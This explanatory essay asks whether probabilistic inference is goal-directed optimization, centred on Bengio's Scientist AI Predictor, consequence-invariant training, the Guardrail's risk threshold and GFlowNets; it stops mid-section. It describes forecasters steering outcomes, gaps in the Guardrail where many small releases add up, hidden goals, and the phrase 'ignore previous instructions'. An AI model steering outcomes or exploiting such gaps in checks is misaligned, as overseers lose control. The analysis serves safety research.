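# Whether probabilistic inference counts as goal-directed optimization

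## Posterior inference, optimization and goal-directedness explained

Probabilistic inference means using evidence to work out how likely different hypotheses are. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that an AI whose training rewards only good estimates of these probabilities would lack the dangers of an AI that pursues goals in the world. His critics answer that inference is itself optimization, or that inference good enough to be useful will require goal-directed search or lead to it.

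Whether probabilistic inference counts as goal-directed optimization depends a good deal on what "optimization" means, and people use the word for quite different things. Working through a small inference twice shows part of the problem.

### One posterior, two computations

A bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and biased coins that land heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it ten times and gets eight heads. How likely is it that the coin is biased?

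Bayes' rule answers from two ingredients. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the tosses, here 0.5 for "fair" and 0.5 for "biased". The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the tosses that actually came up. A fair coin produces any particular run of eight heads and two tails with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098. A biased coin produces the same run with probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.00671. The rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

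P(biased | tosses) = (0.5 × 0.00671) / (0.5 × 0.00671 + 0.5 × 0.00098) ≈ 0.87

The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis given the data. A program can compute it by enumeration. It lists the hypotheses, multiplies each one's prior probability by its likelihood, and divides each product by the sum of all the products. The program doesn't start with a guess and improve it.

The second route does involve a guess that gets better. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, lies from another, p:

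KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) · ln( q(h) / p(h) ), summed over the hypotheses h

It is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. So a program could start with any q and adjust it until its divergence from the posterior reaches zero. This looks useless at first, because the posterior is exactly what the program lacks. But the posterior is just prior times likelihood, call it w(h), divided by a constant Z, and substituting w(h)/Z for p(h) gives

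KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) · ln( q(h) / w(h) ) + ln Z

The last term is the same whatever q is, so the program can ignore it and minimize the first term, which contains only known quantities. If the program starts by giving "biased" a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.41, and the slope shows that raising the probability will reduce it. At 0.8 the divergence has fallen to 0.02, and at 0.95 it has risen again to 0.03. It reaches its minimum of zero at 0.87.

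The two programs give the same answer to the same question, but only one of them contains an optimizer, and nobody could tell from the answer alone which program produced it. So inference isn't inherently optimization. Bayes' rule can always be restated as a minimization problem, but applying it doesn't require running a minimizer.

### Why large problems force approximation

Enumeration works for two hypotheses, but 300 yes-or-no unknowns have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all of them, so any serious system has to approximate. The usual approximations all involve either a search or a training run, which gives the critics' case some support.

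Markov chain Monte Carlo replaces the full list with a random walk. At each step the program is at one hypothesis, proposes a move to another, and compares their values of prior times likelihood. It moves if the new value is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. For the coin, it always accepts a move from "fair" to "biased" and accepts the return move about 15% of the time. In the long run the walk spends 87% of its steps at "biased", which matches the posterior probability. The program never has to compute the posterior's denominator, because it cancels out of every comparison. The walk keeps moving between hypotheses, whereas a program that stopped at the best one would settle on "biased" and give no indication of how sure one should be. The method can be slow when the plausible hypotheses lie far apart, because the walk can stay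 near one of them for a very long time.

Variational inference applies the minimization described in the last section at scale. The programmer picks a family of manageable distributions, such as those that treat the unknowns as independent, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters until the divergence from the posterior is as small as the family allows. This is usually faster than a random walk, but if the posterior has two separate peaks and the family can represent only one, the optimizer tends to fit a single peak and assign it too much probability.

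Amortized inference does most of its computation in advance. For the coin, a programmer could simulate many thousands of draws from the bag, show a neural network the number of heads in each case, and penalize it more the less probability it gave to the kind of coin actually drawn. The network that does best on average outputs 0.87 for eight heads and about 0.10 for five. After training, each answer takes a single pass through the network, with no random walk or descent. GFlowNets, which learn to build objects step by step so that each comes up in proportion to a given reward, similarly move much of the computation for sampling into training. An amortized network may be badly wrong on data unlike anything in its training. If it is large enough, it might also come to run a search inside that single pass, which is the worry about inner optimizers.

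### Three senses of "optimization"

People use "optimize" in three senses. Training optimizes when it changes a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that scores the model's errors. A computation optimizes when it searches through candidate answers for a good one. A system optimizes when it steers the world toward some set of states and keeps it there. Optimization in the first sense produced the amortized coin network, but the network does no optimizing of any kind when it answers a question. The variational program optimizes in the second sense, without any training, and a crew of builders optimizes in the third.

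Critics who call inference optimization are clearly right if they mean training, for any system that learns by gradient descent, and often right if they mean search. Whether that is cause for alarm depends on how training and search are linked to goal-directed steering. Two essays from the AI alignment literature have done the most to distinguish these three senses of optimization.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process. Selection is what a standard optimization algorithm does: it constructs and scores one candidate after another, and only the final output counts. Control is what a heat-seeking missile does. The missile follows a single path rather than trying many and keeping the best, and each adjustment changes what it can do next. Saying that it hits a small target therefore means comparing its path with others it could have taken but didn't. Demski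 likens the difference between selection and control to that between map and territory, because a search is only as good as the model it runs in, while a controller's success depends on what actually happens.

The variational coin program is a nearly pure case of selection, because nothing outside the computer changes when it tries 0.8 and then 0.95. A thermostat is a controller that does no search. A chess program does both selection and control, because it must play each game once, move by move, and it chooses each move by examining many possibilities. Demski thinks this combination is the best known way to build a powerful controller, so a strong search program deserves some attention even though it is harmless on its own. He also points out that selection can depend on control. Examining each candidate takes computing time, so a clever search has to decide which one to examine next, which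 is a small control problem. An inference engine good enough to choose its own next calculation would face the same kind of problem, though it would be controlling its own use of the processor.

Demski's essay replies to earlier work on inner optimizers, which reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that run an internal search guided by an explicit objective. In that sense, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though its designers optimized it to hold water. Likewise, the coin network is not an optimizer merely because training optimized it. Demski objects that this usage excludes plants and other systems that pursue complicated ends without any visible search. He admits that his own distinction is closer to a pair of clusters than to a definition, and that it may classify methods of analysis better than objects.

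### Where the target states lie

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines optimization in terms of physical systems rather than algorithms. He calls a physical system an optimizing system if it tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even when it is disturbed along the way. Builders on a construction site are an example. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it in the morning, and the site still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. Billiard balls don't meet the definition, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest.

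A short program that computes the square root of two also qualifies. It holds an estimate and repeatedly moves it down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program corrects the damage and arrives at the same answer, which very little computer code would do. For gradient descent in general, Flint describes the target configurations as physical states of the computer in which certain memory cells hold the right value.

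The same analysis applies to a Monte Carlo sampler for the coin. The sampler keeps moving between "fair" and "biased" indefinitely, but its running tally eventually settles at 87%, wherever the sampler starts and even if its current hypothesis is overwritten mid-run. It is therefore an optimizing system in Flint's sense, and its target states are those in which a few memory cells hold a number close to 0.87. The enumerating program is not an optimizing system, because if one of its products is corrupted, its answer will be wrong. By Flint's own account, a feed-forward network that identifies faces in images is not one either. The same applies to a trained network for amortized inference, as long as it does no internal search.

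Memory cells are part of the world, so the sampler does steer the world, as Flint would insist. It is more useful to ask how much disturbance its convergence survives. The sampler recovers from changes to a couple of variables. If someone unplugs the computer, the sampler does nothing to restore the power, whereas the builders would go and look for a generator. Flint treats this as a matter of degree and illustrates it with a ball in a valley. Gravity alone brings the ball to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball down, the ball will reach the bottom despite the barrier. A sampler begins to look dangerous when its convergence becomes robust to what people do to the computer.

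Flint's definition includes systems that are not agents, and he does not claim otherwise. A tree growing to its full height is an optimizing system, though no part of it does the optimizing. He suggests that a system is closer to agency when a tiny change, such as one flipped sign in the robot's code, redirects the whole system to a different target. This criterion is still too broad for present purposes, because changing the number of heads stored in the sampler's memory makes it converge just as reliably on another posterior.

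### Why "it maximizes something" is too weak

Every system maximizes some function, so the existence of such a function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah constructs a utility function for any policy, meaning a rule that specifies which action follows each possible history. The function equals 1 when the action is the one the policy would take after that history and 0 otherwise, so the policy maximizes it perfectly. The same construction works for a robot that twitches at random.

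Shah argues that intelligence alone does not establish that a system will be goal-directed. He is responding to an argument based on coherence theorems in decision theory, which show that anyone whose choices cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is following a dominated strategy, one that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. The argument is that a very intelligent system would presumably avoid such strategies, so it would look like a maximizer of expected utility, and such maximizers are dangerous. Shah rejects the last step because every possible behaviour, including harmless behaviour, can be described as maximizing expected utility. He leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems anyway.

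The replies accept the argument's logic but dispute how much it matters. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but relies on a stronger condition, that a system is goal-directed if modelling it as a maximizer is actually useful. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that pressure toward coherence can make some behaviours more probable even if it rules none out. Both replies seem fair, but neither shows that a system is goal-directed just because it can be described as maximizing something. Saying that a Bayesian predictor "maximizes the accuracy of its posterior" only identifies a function that it maximizes. Judging whether the predictor is dangerous requires looking at which function that is and at what the system would do if circumstances were different.

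### Stricter accounts of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that explaining a system in terms of beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance, is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. This stance helps predict how animals behave but adds nothing to what physics already predicts about planets.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimizes, then apply Bayes' rule to observed behaviour to get the probability that a system is one or the other. They test this on the movements of an object in a toy grid world. The method addresses Shah's construction because its prior favours utility functions with short descriptions. A utility function that merely restates the policy action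 by action is as long as the policy, so it explains the behaviour no more briefly than the device description does.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the verdict with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their running example is a mouse in a corridor, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. To score the mouse with respect to getting the cheese, they consider every level of success that a mouse could achieve, from always missing to always succeeding. For each level they write down the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond its competence. They then find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's real movements and subtract the score of a blind guess:

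MEG(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( ln π_maxent(D | what the mouse observes) − ln 1/n ) ]

Here π is the actual behaviour, D is a decision, n is the number of options, and the maximum is taken over the set of maximally random policies. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options. In this simple case, the score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the mouse's choices and a fair coin toss.

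The measure gives a system a score of zero toward anything it cannot influence. A program that forecasts rain cannot be goal-directed toward rain if nobody reads its forecasts, however accurate they are. Once people act on the forecasts, a zero score is no longer guaranteed. The score also depends on how hard the supposed goal is to reach. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues scored policies that were optimal for goal regions of different sizes. The score toward the stated goal fell as the region grew, because succeeding at something easy is weak evidence of trying.

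They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables one chooses, so a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right one. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, which is Shah's point in another form, so they see little use in scoring a language model against the text it produces. They also note that because the score reflects behaviour under one set of conditions, it can make a side effect look like a goal.

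Suppose a gambler reads the coin program's output and divides her stake between "biased" and "fair" in the proportions printed. Her wealth grows fastest in the long run if those proportions match the true posterior. The program prints exactly that, so it gets the maximum score for goal-directedness toward her wealth, even though it contains no information about her wealth. If she started swapping the two proportions before betting, a program optimizing for her wealth would print 0.13 instead of 0.87, but the coin program would still print 0.87.

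*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes roughly this test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. This account bears most closely on Bengio's claim, but it has its own complications. A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater would still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test, even though Flint counts the thermostat, heater and room together as an optimizing system. A network with fixed parameters may not adapt even though the process that trained it does. If retraining under new conditions would change the network's answers because the old ones no longer had the same effects, then the policy does adapt to its consequences, only more slowly, so anyone testing a trained predictor has to test its training process too.

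Kenton and colleagues' method also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG gives a degree, and MacDermott and colleagues note that Kenton's method requires someone to label by hand which variables are mechanisms. The philosopher Matthew Tugby describes an older difficulty. Reviewing attempts to define goals by what a system would do in other circumstances, he finds it hard to state such a definition without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. The counterfactual test can still be useful, but borderline cases will remain.

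In the cases that follow, a system is "goal-directed" if it selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about, and adjusts them when circumstances change so that it still reaches those outcomes. The first condition comes from the ordinary notion of a goal and the second from Kenton and colleagues. The cases are classified using three questions.

1. What quantity is being improved? It may be an epistemic target, meaning fit to evidence or to a posterior, or a world-state target, meaning something that happens after people or machines use the output.
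2. What does the search range over: beliefs, answers or actions?
3. Is anything selected because of the effect its output has on the world?

The third question applies to how a system is developed as well as to how it answers. Suppose the developers of the amortized coin network train ten versions on the same epistemic target, then release the one whose answers left customers most satisfied. The loss function doesn't include customer satisfaction, and no version searches over anything when it runs, but the developers have still selected for an effect on the world by choosing which version to release.

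## Bengio's Scientist AI Predictor

Scientist AI is Bengio's design for a system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities but pursues no goals. He and twelve colleagues proposed it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In a second paper, published in 2026, a team he led at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, focused on one component, the Predictor, and tried to prove that training is unlikely to make it dangerous.

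### The 2025 claim

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that dangerous agency rests on three "pillars". Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the ways a system can act on the world. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, which they describe as breaking a symmetry. They think that removing any one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Because agency comes in degrees, they try both to eliminate goal-directedness and to restrict affordances.

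They illustrate the idea with classifiers. They don't count a classifier as goal-directed if it learns by log likelihood, a penalty like the coin network's, but they say it does have a preference if the designer gives one class twice as much weight. For a photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, the first classifier would ideally report a 50% chance of a cat, while one that weights cats double would report 67%. The second classifier is biased, but nothing in its training rewards it for what happens after someone reads its answer, so this definition includes skewed estimators as well as agents.

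In the design, a world model would generate causal theories of the data, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and an inference machine would average over the theories to answer questions. The system's only "actions" would be probabilities. It would carry no memory from one query to the next, because a system has to keep track of a goal to pursue it. Because each well-posed question has exactly one correct posterior probability, a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer based on its effects.

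Bengio and colleagues knew that an AI's answers affect the world through the people who read them. They wrote that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. To prevent this, they proposed fixing the training objective in advance and isolating it from real-world interactions, so that training could lower the loss only by changing the network's parameters.

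### What changed in 2026

The 2025 paper contains no equations, and much of its argument relies on what the finished system would lack, such as memory and lasting goals. The 2026 paper's argument rests mainly on how developers train the system. Bengio and colleagues now claim that a Predictor can forecast what agents will do, and what its own answers would cause, without selecting outputs to achieve goals, provided that training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls such a system "disinterested" because it has no stake in the outcomes.

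The architecture also changed, so that one Predictor now supplies all the probabilities and a second model, the Explainer, only suggests what to consider. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues relied heavily on questions about an imaginary world in which the system's answer has no influence. They now treat each released answer as an event whose effects the Predictor can estimate. They also say that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

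### Keeping claims apart from facts

Most text consists of people's claims, so a model that learns to continue it learns to produce the claims people tend to make, whether or not they are true. The 2026 design therefore begins by rewriting the training data, a step Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. Each item becomes one of two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone ran, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date.

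Bengio and colleagues give the example of a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the FAQ did state this. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to give it a probability. The method also handles sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which is a claim. A moral statement likewise becomes a record that somebody made it, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the Predictor will converge on the moral truth.

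Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. A drug company's brochure states that compound C relieves migraine. Before anyone reads it, the probability that the compound works is 0.2. The company would print the claim with probability 0.9 if the compound worked and 0.6 if it didn't. The probability of finding the claim in the brochure is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

and the probability that the claim is true, given that the brochure makes it, is 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27. A model that imitates brochures learns the first number, and a user who wants to know about migraine needs the second.

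Getting the second number right depends on facts being the simplest explanation of claims. Bengio and colleagues expect this to hold, since one fact about compound C would account for brochures, trial reports and patients' complaints, but they say the premise needs empirical testing. Developers could, for instance, ask the Predictor about the same claim in factual form, as a communication act, in paraphrase and in translation, and check that the answers are consistent. If the Predictor had learned to treat "C relieves migraine" as "people in this industry say that C relieves migraine", its probabilities would look sensible but would measure how likely people are to make the claim rather than how likely it is to be true.

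Contextualization doesn't remove anything from the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary next-word prediction could in principle be recovered by asking the Predictor how a text would continue. The Predictor would still have to model people's goals, strategies and lies, because those help to explain what people write. Expressions of a goal become evidence about the person who wrote them, and the network isn't trained to continue in that person's voice. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues propose training the Predictor from scratch, not from an existing language model.

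### From a question to a released answer

The Predictor takes a query, made up of a condition x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. It keeps no record of earlier queries. Its target is the posterior P_n, which comes from a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, updated on a fixed dataset of n records. The training objective J scores how far the Predictor is from that target:

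J(Q) = 0 if Q gives the posterior probability for every query, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise

The Predictor is trained to perform amortized inference with an epistemic target. Bengio and colleagues accept that this training involves optimization but deny that it selects Predictors for the downstream effects of their answers.

The posterior requires averaging over far too many unobserved facts to list. The Explainer, a trained generative model, proposes a small set that seem relevant to the query. If somebody asks whether a planned trial will find that compound C works, the Explainer might propose "C relieves migraine". When a communication act asserts a claim, it must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. The Predictor then supplies the probabilities. If the trial would succeed with probability 0.8 when C works and 0.1 when it doesn't, the answer is

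0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.1 ≈ 0.29

For larger sets of proposals, the system draws samples and averages them. During training, the Explainer's proposals also give the network practice at judging facts that nobody observed directly. The Explainer carries out a kind of search over explanations, but this search affects the outside world only through the final probability.

The Scaffold is the code around the Predictor. It selects which questions to ask, which answers to release and whether to use other tools, and all its selection criteria must be explicit and open to audit. The Scaffold also runs any database searches or programs the system needs. Any learned component that chooses these tool calls must be scored only on improving the fit to the posterior, not on effects on the world.

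The Guardrail is the part of the Scaffold that checks an answer for danger. The designers name a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates its probability twice, once supposing that the Scaffold releases the answer and once supposing that it withholds it. The Guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

increase in risk = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), or zero if that is negative

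If the increase reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds the answer. Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69, so the Guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises it from 40% to 41% adds 0.04 and passes, even though the absolute increase in probability is ten times larger. The threshold therefore allows a larger absolute increase when harm is already fairly likely than when it is rare.

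Small increases can also accumulate. If twenty answers each added 0.4 to the log-odds of harm and the effects summed, each answer would pass, but the probability of harm would rise from 0.1% to about 75%. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and require a separate argument that the whole sequence of releases is safe. They suggest spreading a fixed risk budget over a deployment's answers. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false for a system that warns hospitals about drug interactions.

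The Guardrail selects answers for their predicted effects. Bengio and colleagues agree, but defend this by arguing that designers chose the criterion and anyone can inspect it. Whether anything in the Predictor is selected for its effect on the world depends on how the Predictor is trained.

### What training may not reward

Bengio and colleagues first state the restriction on training in ordinary language. The objective, the rule for updating parameters and the rule for choosing which checkpoint (saved version) to keep must be free of any signal that favours or disfavours a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. Training that meets this restriction is consequence-invariant.

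Bengio and colleagues' rule excludes training on users' approval. It would also stop developers from releasing five checkpoints for a month, scoring their forecasts against events and keeping the most accurate one, though this looks like a test of predictive skill alone. That checkpoint might have won because its forecasts led people to behave more predictably, and keeping it would select for that effect. Under the rule, developers must compare checkpoints only on the fixed dataset.

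The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, and the Guardrail would be useless without such predictions. Events after deployment may also enter a larger dataset as ordinary observations for a later training run. To keep training from favouring an account of the past because of what it implies for the future, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective in two. One half trains the beliefs that explain the dataset. The other trains predictions about the future, and the software blocks it from altering those beliefs. They have not yet shown that the split satisfies the formal version of their requirement.

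The informal rule covers only a single training run. If a company trained a new Predictor every year and kept funding whichever kind its customers liked, it would still be selecting Predictors for their effects, as with the ten coin networks.

### Shuffling the future

The formal definition uses a symmetry because it is generally hard to tell what a training signal is "because of". Bengio and colleagues divide the variables of their model into past and future. The past includes the dataset, everything that might have caused it and the causal models themselves. The future includes the Predictor's released answers and everything they influence. A consequence shuffle, written σ, is a one-to-one mapping from the set of possible worlds onto itself that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event.

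For example, a charity will toss a fair coin tomorrow. If it lands heads, the charity will build a school with probability 0.8 and otherwise build nothing. If it lands tails, the same goes for a clinic. There are four possible futures:

| Future | Prior probability | Its partner under σ |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, school | 0.4 | Tails, clinic |
| Heads, nothing | 0.1 | Tails, nothing |
| Tails, clinic | 0.4 | Heads, school |
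| Tails, nothing | 0.1 | Heads, nothing |

Each future has the same probability as its partner, so σ is a legitimate shuffle. Simply swapping heads and tails would not be legitimate for a coin known to land heads 80% of the time, because the prior assigns the two results different probabilities.

A Predictor is consequence-invariant if shuffling makes no difference to its answers:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx), for every shuffle σ and every query whose shuffled version is also an allowed query

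In the example, the probability of a school given heads must equal the probability of a clinic given tails. A Predictor that output 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second would violate the condition.

The exact posterior always satisfies it, and the proof is short. Write P₀ for the prior and D for the dataset. A posterior probability is a ratio of two prior probabilities, and the shuffle changes neither of them:

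P_n(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D) = P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D) = P_n(y | x)

D belongs to the past, so shuffling "y, x and D" gives "σy, σx and D". The middle step then works because a shuffle preserves the prior probability of any event. For the charity, both ratios are 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Invariance is weaker than accuracy, since a Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is invariant but useless. A violation doesn't show that a Predictor has a goal, because the one that answered 0.9 and 0.7 may just have made uneven mistakes. Bengio and colleagues expect nearly every partly trained network to make such mistakes, so they impose the condition on the training process instead. The objective must give a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same score. A training step from one Predictor to another must also be exactly as likely as the corresponding step between their shuffled counterparts.

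An objective with a hidden bias towards schools would fail the formal condition, because it would score a Predictor whose answers encouraged schools above an equally accurate one whose answers encouraged clinics. Bengio and colleagues use this reasoning to connect the formal condition to the informal rule, but they leave the exact relation between the two for future work. An objective can also fail the condition when nobody intends to favour schools. If training included twice as many questions about schools as about clinics, mistakes about schools would affect the score more, and the scores would no longer match. Developers would have to balance the questions deliberately, which seems difficult when people write far more about some futures than about others.

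### A forecast that pushes a random walk

Bengio and colleagues test the definition on a case where a forecaster can influence what it predicts. A marker starts at zero on the number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each step, the forecaster releases a probability that the marker will go right. If that forecast lies between 0.25 and 0.75, it becomes the actual probability, so any forecast in that range is correct once released.

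Requiring accuracy does not restrain the forecaster here. It could forecast 0.75 whenever the marker was left of +5 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. The marker would drift to +5 and hover there, and every forecast would be perfectly calibrated.

Consequence-invariance does restrain it. Consider a shuffle that mirrors the line, exchanging left with right and turning each released forecast q into 1 − q. If the forecasting system is invariant, then

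Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z)

so its forecasts for opposite positions must add up to one. At zero the forecast has to be 0.5.

| Position | Forecasts that steer to +5 | Forecasts that steer to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| +3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The forecasts at −3 and +3 that steer the marker to +5 sum to 1.5, so an invariant Predictor cannot give them. Those that steer it to zero sum to 1, so invariance allows them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception, that invariance does not prevent steering toward a target that the mirror leaves in place. The marker and the forecaster that steers it to zero form an optimizing system in Flint's sense, since the marker returns to zero after being pushed to either side.

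The mirror condition also permits steering toward a symmetric pair of targets. A forecaster could push the marker toward +5 whenever it was on the right and toward −5 whenever it was on the left, and chance would decide which target the marker reached. If the harm were the marker ending up far from where it started, the condition would not protect against it.

More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, Bengio and colleagues bend the line into a circle and start the marker at a random position. Every rotation is now a shuffle, so an invariant Predictor must give the same forecast everywhere and cannot make the marker settle at any chosen point.

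### How far the guarantee reaches

The random-walk result depends on the prior. The mirror counts as a shuffle only because Bengio and colleagues gave every possible set of released forecasts equal prior probability. If the prior had instead assigned probability 1 to the forecasts steering the marker to +5, the mirror, which exchanges left and right, would no longer preserve the prior. The forecaster that steers to +5 would then match the posterior exactly and count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies is sensitive to the prior in this way.

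The condition also does not apply when past data already determine that an event will happen, because no shuffle can change the event and so there is nothing to compare. It still covers influence through the Predictor's own released answers, since those answers are in the future.

A difficulty between these extremes matters more for real harms. In the model, the random noise behind future events is perfectly even, so many shuffles are guaranteed to exist. But the partner of "the operators lose the ability to shut the system down" might be a scattered set of outcomes with the same total probability and no short description in any language. The charity's school and clinic are easy to pair, but it is hard to think of a similar partner for losing control of an AI. Invariance only compares queries that the Predictor can receive. Bengio and colleagues say that protection depends on how many partners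 the allowed queries can express. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

Testing cannot easily show that a Predictor meets the definition. To expose a violation, a tester has to find a shuffle that moves the relevant events and then observe the Predictor answering differently, so failing to find a violation proves little. Bengio and colleagues present the definition as a specification to design toward, and admit that outsiders could hardly certify it by observing behaviour. The definition makes clear what training must not favour. A separate bound, which rests on further assumptions, limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway.

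LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and addresses one risk, the Predictor developing hidden goals of its own. The argument does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or the safety of more capable agents built on the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also exclude adversarial queries and instructions hidden in text, though they expect contextualization to help, because "ignore previous instructions" would reach the Predictor as something a source wrote. They also leave out interactions between several Predictors and cases where someone engineers the prior or the data so that an honest posterior causes harm. Their claims about accuracy hold in the limit of enough data and computing power.

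These exclusions make LawZero's claim that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" too broad. Within the design, an error that hides a danger raises the loss, so accuracy and honesty support each other. But a more accurate Predictor would also be more useful to someone designing a weapon, a kind of misuse that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025.

### Objections from the forum

The 2025 proposal drew several objections about agency when the team posted *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on an online forum. One commenter liked the direction but thought it drew far too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. They wrote that they could easily train a model that only classifies chess moves by quality, and that it would become a player as soon as somebody labeled its outputs "moves". Another objection was that a powerful enough system would form hypotheses about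 itself, whatever its designers intended. A third was that the system might choose among several world models that all fit the data, even if every answer had to be consistent.

The main respondent, who described the paper's arguments as Bengio's views rather than their own, defended a more modest claim, that training methods lie on a spectrum of how likely they are to produce an agent. At one end, a system trained on a company's stock price, taking many actions a second over several years, would almost certainly become a powerful agent if it became competent at all. Reinforcement learning for language models is less extreme, because the tasks are shorter and more loosely tied to the outside world. At the other end, the training signal depends directly on the model's outputs and ignores their effects. The respondent said an agent could still appear there by accident, but that this is much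 less likely.

The commenter accepted the spectrum but still expected agents to emerge more readily. A model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply what it had learned to its own situation. People may also unintentionally build an agent around any system whose outputs reach the world in some consistent way.

The 2026 design addresses some of this. The chess example still holds, since a Scaffold that plays the highest-rated move would be a player, even though the classifier inside it was never selected for winning. The exact posterior leaves no choice among world models, because it averages over all the models that fit and gives one number. But a real network only approximates that number, so the objection still applies to the remaining error.

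Another commenter suggested that if agency makes a system more capable for a given amount of computing power, a less agentic method may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might bring some of the agency back. Their example was choosing a network's parameters at random until the loss happened to be low, a method nobody thinks is safer than gradient descent. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply to the broader worry about competition by assigning active work to the Scaffold, but they don't compare how much computing power the two approaches would need.

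The bluntest objection was that anyone who acts on the system's advice has turned it into an agent. The main respondent rejected this with an argument similar to Kenton and colleagues' test. A dangerous agent chooses its outputs to cause some outcome, so it has to change them if people plan to react differently. An oracle's answers depend on what is true, so they stay the same however people plan to use them. The respondent excluded forecasts that change the events they describe.

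That argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a bridge will hold. Another commenter raised a harder case, in which someone asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installs whatever comes back. The Predictor cannot answer that request alone, because it only returns probabilities for statements it is given. Something else has to propose candidate programs and decide which one to install, and Bengio's design allows that part to be an agent.

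## GFlowNets, samplers that can be trained as reinforcement learning agents

Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, in 2021 to find a diverse set of molecules that bind to a target protein. A GFlowNet builds each molecule step by step and is trained to produce it with probability proportional to its reward. It can also build hypotheses. If the reward for a hypothesis is its prior probability times its likelihood, the network samples from the posterior, so it is an obvious candidate for the inference that Scientist AI needs.

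GFlowNets are also closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Bengio's design rules out reinforcement learning that gives a system preferences about the future of the world. But papers from 2023 and 2024 prove that, with a suitable reward, certain reinforcement learning agents and GFlowNets learn exactly the same behaviour. Critics can fairly ask how a posterior sampler still differs from an agent.

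### Building an object step by step

Suppose a chemist has three fragments, p, q and r, which can make two molecules. Molecule A is r alone and has a reward of 3. Molecule B is p joined to q, in either order, and has a reward of 1. One construction path leads to A and two lead to B. A GFlowNet should produce A 75% of the time and B 25%.

Training tries to satisfy an equation called the trajectory balance condition on every path:

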